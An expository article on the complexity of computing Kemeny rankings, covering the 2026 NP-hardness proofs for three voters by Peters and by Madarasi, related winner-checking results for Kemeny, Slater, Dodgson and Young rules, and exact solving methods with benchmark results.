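In July 2026 Peters proved that the problem is NP-hard for three voters, which also settles the case of five voters. The proof reduces from maximum cut, an NP-complete problem. The input to maximum cut is a number k and a set of points with lines between some of them. The question is whether one can divide the points into a left side and a right side so that at least k lines run from one side to the other. Lines that do so are called cut.

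The voters in Peters's election split 2 to 1 on every pair of candidates, so every margin is 1 and the margin cost of a ranking is the number of majorities it overrides.

Each point of the graph becomes a group of six blocks, A to F, and each block contains M candidates, where M is a very large number. As in Conitzer's proof, some best ranking keeps every block together, so a block acts as one heavy candidate. Overriding the majority between two blocks costs M². The three voters rank the blocks of a group as follows:

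| Voter | Order of the blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A E F B C D |
| 2 | B D F A C E |
| 3 | C D E A B F |

In most pairs, the candidate whose letter comes earlier in the alphabet wins. For instance, A beats B because voters 1 and 3 prefer A. There are three exceptions. D beats A with the support of voters 2 and 3, E beats B with the support of voters 1 and 3, and F beats C with the support of voters 1 and 2.

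These exceptions create three cycles: D beats A, A beats B and B beats D; E beats B, B beats C and C beats E; F beats C, C beats D and D beats F. Any order of the blocks must override at least one majority in each cycle, and no two cycles share a majority, so every order overrides at least three. Two orders override exactly three. ABCDEF overrides the three exceptions, and DAEBFC overrides B's victory over D and C's victories over D and E.

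No other order overrides as few as three majorities. The cycles D-A-C-D, E-B-D-E and F-C-E-F also have no majority in common, so an order that overrides only three majorities must break all six cycles with those three. Each of the three must therefore lie in one cycle of the original trio and one of the new trio, and only six majorities do. If the order overrides the majority for D over A, it can't override another in D-A-C-D, so it respects C over D and must break F-C-D-F by overriding F over C. The same reasoning forces it to override E over B, and the result is ABCDEF. If the order respects D over A instead, similar reasoning leads to DAEBFC. Listing all 720 orders also confirms this.

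Each group has two best orders. ABCDEF means that the point is on the left, and DAEBFC means that it is on the right. Both have a penalty of 3M², and any other order has a penalty at least M² higher. All blocks of lower-numbered points beat all blocks of higher-numbered points, so the best ranking lists the groups in numerical order.

### How a cut line lowers the cost

For each line joining a point i to a higher-numbered point j, Peters adds two single candidates, here called ℓ and r. Among the blocks of i, ℓ loses only to A, and r loses to A, B, E and F. Among the blocks of j, ℓ loses to every block except F, and r loses only to C and D.

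If i is on the left, its blocks have the order ABCDEF, and ℓ fits directly below A without overriding any majority. If i is on the right, the order is DAEBFC, and every position overrides some majorities, because placing ℓ above A overrides A's victory over ℓ and placing it below A overrides ℓ's victory over D. The best position overrides the majorities between ℓ and one block, of which there are M. Likewise, for the blocks of j, ℓ fits between E and F without overriding any majority if j is on the left, and overrides at least M if j is on the right.

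The candidate r works the other way round. Among the blocks of a point on the right it costs M, for example between F and C in i's group, where only D is out of place. Among the blocks of a point on the left it costs at least 2M. Since the best ranking puts each candidate in the cheaper of the two groups, the costs in units of M are:

| Side of i | Side of j | Cost of ℓ | Cost of r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
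| Left | Left | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Left | Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A cut line costs M less than an uncut one.

For this to work, the choice between i's group and j's group must not change how many majorities are overridden against the other blocks. Peters makes ℓ and r beat the blocks of every point in the first half of the stretch from i to j and lose to those in the second half. Moving either candidate down from i toward j first overrides majorities and then repairs an equal number. Placing the candidate at either end therefore overrides the same number of majorities, and placing it anywhere in between overrides more. This requires a point exactly halfway and some room on either side. Peters gets both by multiplying every point's number by six and filling the gaps with points that have no lines.

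Three ballots are enough to produce all these majorities. Voters 1 and 3 list the groups in increasing order, and voter 2 lists them in decreasing order. Voter 1 inserts the two candidates, ℓ and r, into i's group, as A ℓ E F B r C D. Voter 3 inserts them into j's group, as C D r E A B ℓ F. Voter 2 inserts them into the group halfway between, below B, D and F and above A, C and E. In i's group, voter 2 ranks both candidates above all the blocks and voter 3 ranks both below them, so their votes cancel and voter 1 decides the majorities. In the same way, voter 3 decides in j's group and voter 2 decides in the group halfway between.

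Only the majorities among the line candidates themselves remain. They do not matter, because M is larger than their total number. The lowest margin cost is therefore

constant − M × (largest number of cut lines) + (a remainder smaller than M)

and anyone who knows it can read off the largest cut. A fast method for Kemeny's rule with three voters would solve the maximum cut problem.

The recipe produces enormous elections. For a graph of five points with a line between every two, it gives 30 numbered points and about 166 billion candidates. The number of candidates still grows only polynomially with the size of the graph, which is all the theorem requires. But with elections this large, the proof has no bearing on a contest with three judges and twenty entrants.

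### How the proof was found

Dwork and colleagues asked about three voters in 2001, and the question stayed open for 25 years. Peters had tried for some time to get language models to prove hardness for five voters, with little success. In July 2026 GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model in a mode that encourages it to use many subagents, found a five-voter reduction in one attempt after working by itself for about 6 hours and 45 minutes. The prompt included the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues, along with a warning not to try to produce Conitzer's tournaments with five voters, which earlier models had kept attempting and Peters considered a dead end.

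That reduction was complicated. Its version of the six-block group had 26 candidates, and it needed more candidates as "walls" to keep the ranking in order. Peters had GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 simplify it over many rounds, then asked Claude to work on the three-voter case. Claude made little progress but left notes and scripts. Peters gave these to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra together with the five-voter reduction, and after roughly four hours the model produced a correct three-voter proof.

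More rounds of simplification followed. A SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical conditions, helped to design the six-block group. Peters suggested the renumbering that guarantees a halfway point, and describes the simplification as the main human contribution to the mathematics. Peters also wrote the paper because, in Peters's view, current models are very bad at explaining their thinking to people. With help from Claude models, Peters then formalised the proof that the reduction is correct in Lean, a proof-checking language.

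Péter Madarasi independently proved the same theorem in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, and had essentially finished the manuscript when Peters's preprint appeared on 28 July 2026. Madarasi used ChatGPT for literature search, editing and informal proof checking. Like Peters's proof, Madarasi's starts from maximum cuts and gives each point six blocks with two optimal orders, but it accounts for the cut differently and needs only one candidate per line.

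Madarasi's proof uses graphs in which every point has exactly four lines. One of the two orders for each point puts it into a set X and saves 2M, because one of the six blocks is slightly larger than the others. Each line with both ends in X reduces the saving by M. The number of lines that leave X is four times the number of points in X, minus twice the number of lines inside X. The total saving is therefore M/2 for each line that leaves X, up to a small error. Madarasi's elections are also much smaller. The graph with five points and all ten lines gives 61,460 candidates. The paper also proves that naming the winner and checking a proposed ranking are hard for three voters.

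### The two-thirds threshold

In the three-voter elections every majority is 2 to 1, the narrowest that three voters can produce. Madarasi also asked how large the majorities must be before the problem becomes easy. It is easy when every majority is larger than two thirds, but NP-hard when majorities of exactly two thirds are allowed.

If more than two thirds of the voters support every pairwise majority, there is no three-way cycle. Suppose there were one, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Each voter's ranking can agree with at most two of these three majorities, because agreeing with all three would be circular, so the n voters supply at most 2n agreements. But each majority has more than 2n/3 supporters, so the three require more than 2n agreements in total, which is a contradiction.

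Longer cycles are impossible too. If A beats B and B beats C in a longer cycle, then either C beats A, which closes a three-way cycle, or A beats C, and leaving out B gives a shorter cycle. Repeating this step always ends in a three-way cycle. With no cycles, the order of the majorities is the only Kemeny ranking, and counting the votes is enough to find it.

This argument is classical, but Madarasi proved that it cannot be improved. If every majority need only reach two thirds, the problem is NP-hard, because the three-voter elections meet that requirement. The same threshold separates easy from hard for every fixed number of voters from three up. With nine voters, the problem is easy if every majority has at least seven votes and hard if the requirement is only six. With 100 voters, it is easy at 67 and hard at 66. To build hard elections with more voters, Madarasi copies the three ballots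 and adds pairs of voters with opposite rankings. Copying each ballot three times gives nine voters and majorities of 6 to 3, while adding one opposite pair gives five voters and majorities of 3 to 2.

With four voters, if no pair of candidates ties, every majority is at least 3 to 1. That is more than two thirds, which makes the problem easy. The problem is therefore hard for four voters only because of ties, like those in the construction by Dwork and colleagues. With any other number of voters from three up, a majority can be two thirds or less even without ties. Six voters, for example, can split 4 to 2 on every pair.

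The condition is strict because every pair of candidates must meet it. In the 21-voter example, each majority would need at least 15 votes, and only B's 17 to 4 win over C qualifies. An election that fails the test may still be easy, because narrow majorities don't always form cycles. Bachmeier and colleagues examined the 354 tournaments in PrefLib, a library of real preference data that ranges from elections to sushi and Formula 1 results. Only 60 had cycles. Three voters could have produced 58 of those, and five voters could have produced another. Their solver could not resolve the last one, which had 242 candidates, within the one-day limit.

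### What follows for other rules

Because every margin in the three-voter elections is 1, their Kemeny and Slater rankings are the same. Finding a Slater ranking is therefore also NP-hard for three voters.

The result also extends to rules that combine the distances differently, such as the rule that minimises the largest distance to any voter so that nobody is too unhappy. Madarasi describes a short reduction from Biedl, Brandenburg and Deng. It starts with three voters with rankings P, Q and R and makes three copies of the candidate set. In the new election, one voter ranks the three copies by P, Q and R in turn, another uses Q, R, P, and the last uses R, P, Q. If a ranking S has Kemeny score s in the old election, using S in every copy gives a ranking at distance exactly s from each new voter. Any ranking's distances to the three new voters add up to at least three times the lowest Kemeny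 score of the old election, so its largest distance is at least that score. Minimising the largest distance therefore solves the original Kemeny problem.

The same construction works for the sum of squared distances, which Kemeny had considered as an alternative. If the sum of three numbers cannot fall below a certain value, the sum of their squares is smallest when the numbers are equal and add up to that value. The repeated Kemeny ranking meets both conditions.

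## Is it easier to name only the winner, or to check a proposed ranking?

Many people who use a voting rule do not need to compute a whole ranking. A club electing a president needs only the winner, and a candidate who doubts an official result needs only to check a ranking that somebody else has computed. Under Kemeny's rule, a fast method for either task would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and therefore for finding the full ranking too.

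Naming the winner and checking a proposed ranking both lack an advantage that the score question has. One ranking is enough to prove that a score is reachable, but no known form of short proof can show, for every election, that no better ranking exists.

### Checking a ranking

If every Kemeny ranking had a short proof of its optimality, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists do not believe. To prove that no ranking scores k or less, one could present a Kemeny ranking, the proof that it is optimal, and its score, which would be above k. Deciding whether no ranking scores k or less is coNP-complete, because it is the score question with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped. Every problem in coNP would therefore have short proofs for its "yes" answers, making NP and coNP equal.

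This argument does not settle how hard the task is, because a problem can lack short proofs and still be easier than the hardest problems in coNP. Olivier Hudry conjectured that checking a ranking is one of those hardest problems, and Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021), in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, proved it. Their proof starts from the task of deciding whether a given group of mutual friends is the largest in its network, which was already known to be coNP-complete. Karp's graph turns the users outside the group into a set of arrows whose removal destroys all cycles, and McGarvey's pairs of voters turn the graph into an election. Any ranking that follows the remaining arrows is a Kemeny ranking exactly when the group is the largest. (If someone could simply join the group, it is obviously not the largest, and the proof handles that case separately.)

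In the earlier example of the friends P and Q and the stranger R, the group of P and Q leaves out one user, so its ranking overrides one majority and scores 100, the lowest possible score. The group of R alone leaves out two users, and its ranking scores 102. Checking whether either ranking is optimal is the same as checking whether its group is the largest.

The translation is this direct only because each solution of one problem corresponds to a solution of the other. With three voters it takes more work, because the ranking to be checked must also place the candidates that represent lines of the graph as well as possible. In *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, Madarasi finds these places by computing a minimum cut, which is fast even though finding a maximum cut is hard. Checking a ranking is therefore coNP-complete even with three voters, and so is checking whether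 it is the only Kemeny ranking.

Starting from a good ranking does not help either. According to *On weakly and strongly popular rankings* (2021), a fast method that improves any given ranking, or reports that no improvement exists, could also be used to compute a Kemeny ranking quickly, by starting with any ranking and improving it repeatedly. Each round lowers the score by at least 1, so with 1,000 voters and 50 candidates this takes at most 1,225,000 rounds.

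### Naming the winner

A candidate comes first in some Kemeny ranking exactly when the lowest score of any ranking with that candidate on top equals the lowest score of any ranking. Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel (2006) proved in *The complexity of Kemeny elections* that deciding whether this holds is Theta-2-p-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that can be solved in polynomial time with one batch of questions to an NP solver.

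In the 21-voter example, seven questions asked one after another can replace the batch of 128. The lowest score has 64 possible values, from 0 to 63. Six questions find it by halving the range each time, and a seventh checks whether some ranking with A on top has that score. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (Lampis, 2021) explains that asking many questions in a batch and asking a few in sequence define the same class of problems. With 1,000 voters and 50 candidates, 22 questions are enough. Naming the winner may be harder in theory than answering the score question, but software that can answer such questions needs only a couple of dozen runs to name the winner.

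The hardness comes from comparing two optimal values. Madarasi's proof for three voters starts from two networks, G and H, and the Theta-2-p-complete problem of deciding whether the largest group of mutual friends in G is larger than the largest one in H. (The proof itself uses groups of mutual strangers, which is equivalent.) To turn this into a question about a single network, Madarasi makes two copies of G, adds one new user, and makes everyone in each of these three parts a friend of everyone in the other two. The largest group then has twice as many members as before, plus one. H is doubled in the same way but gets two new users, one of whom is v. Nobody on G's side has a friend on H's side, so every group lies on one side.

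If the largest groups in G and H both have 3 members, the enlarged groups have 7 and 8, so the larger one is on H's side and includes v. If G's largest group has 4 members and H's still has 3, the sizes are 9 and 8, and the larger group doesn't include v. So knowing whether v belongs to the largest group answers the original question. In the election, six blocks of candidates represent each user. These blocks have two best orders, one for members of the group and one for everybody else. Another candidate, c, fits best at the top when v is outside the group and lower down when v is inside, so c wins exactly when G has the larger group.

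The same elections show that it is Theta-2-p-complete to decide whether c is the only possible winner, or whether c ranks above another given candidate in some or in all Kemeny rankings. Lampis had earlier proved that naming the winner under Slater's rule is Theta-2-p-complete with seven voters. Madarasi's result also covers Slater's rule and needs only three voters.

### Rules that only pick a winner

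Dodgson's and Young's rules are based on the fewest changes needed to make each candidate a Condorcet winner, not on a best ranking. The changes are swaps of adjacent candidates on the ballots for Dodgson's rule and removals of voters for Young's.

In the 21-voter example, A loses only to C, by 9 votes to 12. If two of the eight BCA voters swapped C and A, A would beat C by 11 to 10. Without any swaps, A would beat C only after the removal of four voters who prefer C, leaving 9 to 8.

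| Candidate | Defeat to repair | Swaps (Dodgson) | Voters removed (Young) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 to 12 against C | 2 | 4 |
| B | 8 to 13 against A | 3 | 6 |
| C | 4 to 17 against B | 7 | 14 |

A wins under both rules. The counting is easy because each candidate has only one defeat to reverse. With more candidates, choosing which ballots to change becomes harder. Suppose that c needs one more vote against each of six rivals and is close to them only on certain ballots. Each of those ballots lists three of the rivals, then a candidate whom c already beats, and then c. Moving c above all three rivals takes four swaps, including one wasted on the candidate c already beats. If two of the ballots cover all six rivals between them, eight swaps are enough. Otherwise c has to move up on at least three ballots, which takes at least nine swaps. With 300 rivals, the question is whether there are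 100 ballots that together cover each rival exactly once. This is the exact cover problem, which is NP-complete.

*A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006) reports that Bartholdi and colleagues used exact cover in 1989 to prove that deciding whether a candidate needs at most k swaps is NP-complete. On the web page *Voting and social choice*, Bartholdi points out the paradox that a candidate's term may expire before anyone can determine that the candidate won.

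The 1989 paper showed that the winner question is NP-hard but left open whether it belongs to NP. In 1997 *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*, by Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, proved that it is Theta-2-p-complete, so it can belong to NP only if NP equals coNP. The proof uses Klaus Wagner's test for Theta-2-p-hardness. By this test, a problem is Theta-2-p-hard if, for any list of instances of an NP-complete problem with all the "yes" instances first, it can express whether the number of "yes" instances is odd. That number is odd exactly when the odd-numbered places in the list hold one more "yes" than the even-numbered places. The proof turns each instance into an election in which a certain candidate needs k swaps if the answer is "yes" and k + 1 if it is "no". It then adds up the elections from the odd-numbered and even-numbered places separately, and merges the two results into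 one election to compare the totals.

Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel, in *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections*, placed the winner problem for Young's rule in the same class. *On the approximability of Dodgson and Young elections* shows that even a reasonable approximation of Dodgson's full ranking is NP-hard to compute.

For a fixed number of voters, one can find Dodgson's winner in polynomial time, because only the position of the candidate being tested matters on each ballot. With three voters and 20 candidates, there are at most 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations of positions to try for each candidate. Young's rule is easier, since there are only eight possible sets of voters to remove. Three judges can apply either rule to a long list of entrants, whereas Kemeny's rule is NP-hard for three voters.

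In at least one case, naming the winner is easier than computing a score. If voters only approve or disapprove of each candidate, Young's scores are NP-hard to compute but the winner is easy to find, according to *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (2018). Voters who approve of just one of two candidates decide the contest between them, so the candidate with the most approvals beats or ties every other. If the rule accepts ties, this candidate wins without any voters being removed, and there is no need to compute the losers' scores.

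### Proving a loss to the loser

Under a rule that adds up points, a losing candidate can confirm the loss by comparing two totals. Under Kemeny's rule, proving the loss requires a ranking and a reason why every ranking with the loser on top has a higher score. The reason is sometimes obvious. In the 21-voter example, ABC scores 24. Any ranking with B on top overrides A's margin of 5 over B, so it scores at least 21 + 5 = 26, and B has lost.

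Unless NP equals coNP, there cannot be a short proof for every loss or for every win. If every loss had a short proof, the question of whether a candidate wins would belong to coNP. Because that question is Theta-2-p-complete, all of NP would then belong to coNP as well. The same is true of Dodgson's and Young's rules.

If officials publish a full ranking, a candidate who suspects a mistake can prove it by finding one ranking that fits the voters' preferences better. The winner may still be correct, because the true Kemeny ranking may have the same candidate on top. If officials publish only the winner's name, the candidate has no score to compare against, so finding another ranking doesn't prove a mistake.

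Majority cycles can help the officials defend a correct ranking. In the earlier example with four candidates, A beats B by 5, B beats both C and D by 7, C and D each beat A by 3, and C beats D by 1. The ranking BCDA has a margin cost of 5. To prove that no ranking costs less, the officials can assign a weight of 3 to the cycle A-B-C-A and a weight of 2 to the cycle A-B-D-A. Every ranking overrides at least one majority in each cycle. A's victory over B is the only majority in both cycles, and its margin of 5 equals the sum of the two weights. Every other majority in a cycle has a margin at least as large as that cycle's weight. So every ranking has a margin cost of at least 3 + 2 = 5.

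A proof of this kind is always short, because it never needs more cycles than there are majorities, and a computer can find the best charges in polynomial time. If those charges always added up to the lowest margin cost, Kemeny's rule could also be computed in polynomial time. Since the rule is NP-hard, the charges must total less than that cost in some elections, unless P equals NP.

Integer programming solvers can deal with the shortfall by splitting the problem into cases. The solver picks two candidates, separates the rankings that put one ahead from those that put the other ahead, and computes a lower bound for each case. If a bound is not high enough to rule out a better ranking, the solver splits that case again. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra describe SAT solvers as a standard approach to problems in NP and coNP. Many SAT solvers can write each step of their reasoning to a file that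 a much simpler program checks, so a losing candidate can verify the result without trusting the officials or the solver.

A checkable proof may well exist for the disputed election, but it may be very long. Splitting on which candidate ranks higher in each of 20 pairs can produce more than a million cases, and unless NP equals coNP, no other kind of proof is short for every election. With five candidates, however, a list of all 120 rankings and their scores is a complete proof.

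## When can the best ranking be computed exactly?

Unless P equals NP, no method computes a Kemeny ranking quickly for every election, but a computer can solve small elections by scoring every ranking. With ten candidates, there are 3,628,800 rankings to score. With 20, a machine that scored a billion rankings every second would need 77 years. Better methods avoid most of this work.

### Solving small groups first

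Scoring every ranking separately repeats work. Once the top ten of twenty candidates are chosen, the best order of the other ten doesn't depend on how the top ten are ordered, because that order affects only pairs within the top ten. Dynamic programming finds the best order for each group of candidates once and stores the result.

For a group S of candidates, let C(S) be the lowest margin cost of any ranking of S alone. Some member x must come last. Putting x last overrides x's victories over the other members, whatever order they stand in, so the others may as well have their own best order. This gives a recurrence:

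C(S) = the minimum, over all x in S, of C(S without x) + (the margins of x's victories over the rest of S)

In the 21-voter example, every group of two has a penalty of 0, because two candidates can always be ranked in majority order. For the group of three, the penalty for putting A last is 5, the margin by which A beats B. The penalty is 13 for putting B last and 3 for putting C last. The best ranking therefore puts C last and keeps A and B in majority order, which gives ABC.

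Twenty candidates form 1,048,576 groups. For each group, the method tries at most 20 members in last place and adds fewer than 20 margins for each, so filling the table takes at most about 400 million steps, which takes seconds. Every further candidate doubles the number of groups. Thirty candidates need about a trillion steps, and for 40 the table alone has more than a trillion entries. In the experiments in *Partial Kernelization for Rank Aggregation*, by Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier, the method did not finish within five minutes on the two largest of 39 Formula 1 seasons, none of which had more than 28 drivers.

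### One variable for every pair

An integer programme consists of whole-number variables, a quantity to minimise and a list of linear conditions. For Kemeny's rule, the variable x_ab is 1 if a ranks above b and 0 otherwise. Since x_ba is 1 − x_ab, one variable per pair is enough. The quantity to minimise is the margin cost.

Some combinations of values do not describe a ranking, because they run in a circle. For any three candidates a, b and c, the condition

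x_ab + x_bc + x_ca ≥ 1

rules out the circle in which b is above a, c is above b and a is above c. A second condition rules out the opposite circle. Longer circles need no conditions of their own because, as with majorities, each contains a three-way one. With 100 candidates there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, which makes 4,950 variables and 323,400 conditions.

A solver usually begins by allowing fractions between 0 and 1. This easier problem is a linear programme, which can be solved in polynomial time, and its lowest cost can't be higher than that of the best ranking. If the solution contains only whole numbers, it is a Kemeny ranking. Otherwise the solver splits the problem into cases, as described earlier. Ali and Meila found that the linear programme alone reached the optimal cost on all 37 of their web search problems.

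The lower bound from the fractional version can also be far below the true minimum. Overriding every majority by one third satisfies all the conditions, because the three thirds in a majority cycle add up to one override. The lower bound is therefore at most a third of the sum of all margins. In the tournaments that Alon built to imitate randomness, every ranking overrides close to half of the majorities. On such elections, the solver has to close a large gap by splitting the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

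### Splitting the field

Both methods work much better on several small groups than on one large one. Where the extended Condorcet criterion puts one group above the rest, a solver can rank the two parts separately and place the higher group's list on top. If 100 candidates split into five groups of 20, the solver needs only five runs of 400 million steps each.

Finding the groups is easy. Betzler and colleagues start with a single candidate, add everyone who beats a member of the group, and repeat until nobody else qualifies. They do this for every starting candidate and keep the smallest group. In the 21-voter example with the fourth candidate, D, starting with A adds C, who beats A, and then B, who beats C. D beats none of them, so the group is A, B and C, and D goes last.

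A quicker test is to look for a candidate a such that, for every other candidate, at least three quarters of the voters agree on whether a ranks above or below them. Every Kemeny ranking then places a above the candidates a beats and below the candidates who beat a. The proof uses the fact that any two groups of three quarters of the voters have at least half of the voters in common. So if three quarters rank z above a and three quarters rank a above b, at least half rank z above b.

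Suppose a ranking puts b above a, although three quarters of voters prefer a. We can rearrange the stretch from b to a so that the candidates who beat a come first, then a, then b, then the other candidates whom a beats. Every pair whose order changes is now in an order that at least half of the voters prefer, and the order of a and b is one that three quarters prefer instead of at most one quarter. This lowers the score, so the original was not a Kemeny ranking.

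Three quarters is also the lowest threshold that works. Betzler and colleagues show this with ballots of the following pattern:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 31 | x y a b |
| 38 | a b x y |
| 31 | y a b x |

Each of x's contests is 69 to 31, with x losing to a and b and beating y. A rule with a threshold of 69 percent would therefore place x above y. But y beats a and b by 62 to 38, and the only Kemeny ranking is y a b x, which overrides x's victory over y, a margin of 38. A ranking with x above y must override at least one majority involving a and another involving b, with margins of at least 24 each, or 48 in all. The same pattern works for a threshold of 74 percent if 13 candidates take the place of a and b. At 75 percent, y no longer leads those candidates, so the pattern fails.

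The three-quarters rule never splits an election further than the extended Condorcet criterion does, but it takes fewer steps. After it removes the lopsided candidates, the number left is always less than 11 times the average Kendall tau distance between two voters. If two ballots differ on four pairs on average, fewer than 44 candidates remain, even if the election began with thousands.

### Fixing one pair at a time

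Splitting fails when a single majority cycle runs through all the candidates. Even then, it is often possible to prove that one candidate ranks above another. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) builds on the Major Order Theorem, which Milosz and Hamel published in 2020.

Suppose that a beats b, but some Kemeny ranking places b above a, with other candidates in between. We can put a above b by moving b down to just below a, or by moving a up to just above b. Either move gains a's margin over b. The first loses the margins by which b beats the candidates in between, and the second loses the margins by which those candidates beat a. If the two moves together gain more than they lose, at least one of them lowers the score, which is impossible because a Kemeny ranking already has the lowest possible score.

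Nobody knows in advance which candidates stand in between, so the test assumes the worst and includes every candidate z that would make the repairs less attractive. With defeats counted as negative margins, a ranks above b in every Kemeny ranking if

margin of a over b > ½ × (sum over all z of max(0, margin of b over z + margin of z over a))

Once the order of a pair is fixed in this way, certain candidates can't stand between certain others. Those candidates drop out of the sums, so a second round may fix more pairs.

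In the 21-voter example, B beats C by 13. The only other candidate, A, loses to C by 3 and beats B by 5, so the right-hand side is (3 + 5)/2 = 4. Since 13 is greater than 4, B ranks above C. The test fails for A and B, because A beats B by only 5 and the right-hand side is (13 + 3)/2 = 8.

Phung and Hamel's improvement gives the two repairs unequal weights that add up to 1, chosen to make the right-hand side as small as possible. Here the best choice puts all the weight on moving A up, which loses only C's margin of 3 over A. Since 5 is more than 3, A ranks above B. The two fixed pairs give the ranking ABC, which puts A above C although the majority prefers C to A. The extended Condorcet criterion cannot split these three candidates.

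Two additions fix the order of more pairs. The first handles pairs for which both sides of the inequality are equal, but guarantees only that at least one Kemeny ranking satisfies the new constraints. The second finds pairs that only a few candidates, for instance eight or fewer, could stand between, and settles each pair by solving tiny elections. The fixed pairs allow the candidates to be split into smaller groups, and each one removes a variable from the integer programme.

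### When the voters largely agree

A fixed-parameter algorithm's running time is exponential only in some number that measures how complicated the input is, and polynomial in everything else. For Kemeny's rule, a natural choice for this number is d, the average Kendall tau distance between two voters, rounded up. Xia and Zheng (*The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings*, 2020) cite a dynamic programme by Betzler and four co-authors whose running time grows like 16^d × d² n² m² log m. Because the running time grows only as a low power of the number of candidates, the method can handle very long lists if d is small.

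But d has to be very small. The exponential factor is about a million when d is 5 and about a trillion when d is 10. With 100 candidates there are 4,950 pairs, so voters who agree on 99 percent of them still have a d of about 50, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

Some other measures of agreement do not help, even in theory. One is the average range, where a candidate's range is the spread between the highest and lowest places that voters give it. The problem remains NP-hard when the average range is only two. Adding many candidates whom all voters put last in the same order lowers the average range but leaves the hard part of the election unchanged. These extra candidates do not change d, because d counts disagreements without dividing by the number of candidates.

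### Results on real and artificial votes

Betzler and colleagues tested their reductions on web searches. They sent 37 search terms to Google, Lycos, MSN Live Search and Yahoo!, collected up to 1,000 results from each, and kept the sites that all four returned. They dropped one term with only 18 sites, which left 36 elections with four voters and 55 to 163 candidates each. The reductions took at most four seconds. The reductions and an exact method for the remaining groups together solved 22 of the 36 elections within five minutes.

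The results varied widely between search terms. For "alcoholism", the reductions ranked all 115 sites in a tenth of a second. For "telecommuting", they settled the first nine and the last 13 of 131 sites but left the order of the 109 in between unresolved. Partial answers can still be useful, since people mostly look at the top of a list of search results. The first seven places were settled for every search term, and the first 40 for 70 percent of them.

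The reductions did even better on sports results. An integer programme took 103 seconds to rank 33 ski jumpers from four World Cup seasons, but after the reductions the ranking took milliseconds. No method could rank 69 cross-country skiers within five minutes until the reductions cut the problem to two groups of 12 and 15. In the largest test, a ranking of 1,349 mathematicians by their number of web hits, the reductions settled only the top 31 and the bottom 31 and left 1,287 in between.

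The size of election that can be solved exactly depends heavily on the solver. Betzler and colleagues used the free program GLPK, which could not solve any election with more than 50 candidates without the reductions. Ali and Meila used the commercial program CPLEX in a comparison of 104 algorithms, most of them approximate, on 49 data sets. Their web search problems came from 37 queries to four engines. For each query, they combined the top 100 results from each engine, which gave about 315 candidates, and completed each engine's ranking by adding the results it had missed to the end in random order. CPLEX found the optimum in every instance.

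Its running time on the web searches grew roughly exponentially with the number of candidates. Over all the data, the best predictor of running time was the average distance from the voters' rankings to the ranking by Borda's rule. In a fitted curve that accounts for 95 percent of the variation on a logarithmic scale, running time grows as about the 1.46th power of this distance. Since Borda's ranking is quick to compute, the distance can indicate in advance whether an exact solution would take too long.

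Ali and Meila distinguish three levels of consensus among voters. When consensus is strong, many methods find the optimum, and Borda's rule is usually enough. When it is weak, as in the web searches, voters agree on part of the order, often near the top, and a search that takes more computation can improve the result noticeably. When there is no consensus, the votes look almost random. An exact solver can still find the optimum, and in one of their tests CPLEX took about 20 seconds on eight processor cores to do so for 100 nearly random ballots over 50 candidates. However, a single new ballot may change the optimal ranking completely, so Ali and Meila consider it misleading to attach meaning to it.

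To tell the regimes apart, they divide the Kemeny score of Borda's ranking by a lower bound, the number of voters in the minority summed over all pairs. If the ratio is close to 1, Borda's score is close to the best possible. The ratio was below 1.02 for all their artificial data, whether consensus was strong or absent, and highest for the web searches. In the 21-voter example, Borda's ranking BAC scores 29 against a lower bound of 21, a ratio of 1.38, and the best ranking scores 24. The ratio can also be high when Borda's ranking is already optimal, as in a perfectly symmetrical three-way cycle.

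### How far pair-fixing reaches

Phung and Hamel ran experiments on more and larger elections, using artificial ballots drawn from Mallows' model. In this model, a ballot's probability is multiplied by a fixed factor, called the dispersion, for each step away from a central ranking. When the dispersion is near 0, almost every ballot matches the central ranking, and when it is 1, all ballots are equally likely. At 0.9, a voter correctly orders two candidates who are adjacent in the central ranking only 53 percent of the time, but rarely reverses two who are far apart.

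For 100 candidates, they generated 2,400 elections with 5 to 20 voters and dispersions from 0.75 to 0.98, and ran everything on a laptop. Their baseline split each election by the extended Condorcet criterion, then ran the commercial solver Gurobi with its own shortcuts switched on. Their method first fixed the order of some pairs of candidates, then ran Gurobi with those shortcuts switched off. Every election finished within 300 seconds except four, all with five voters and a dispersion of 0.98.

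At dispersions of 0.85 and 0.9, the stronger version of the pair-fixing method cut the solving time by an average factor of 200 to 1,000, depending on the setting. At 0.98, where the votes are almost random and the problem is hardest, the factor was between 1.5 and 6.

With 500 candidates and ten voters, the averages over 100 elections show where the method stops working:

| Dispersion | Pairs fixed | Largest group, extended Condorcet criterion alone | Largest group after fixing pairs |
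|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 27 | 11 |
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 58 | 17 |
| 0.85 | 99.6% | 206 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 98.9% | 484 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 95.0% | 500 | 496 |

At 0.85, the candidates split into groups that an exact solver can handle easily. At 0.95, the method still fixes the order of 95 percent of the pairs, but the remaining 5 percent link almost all 500 candidates into one group, so splitting doesn't help.

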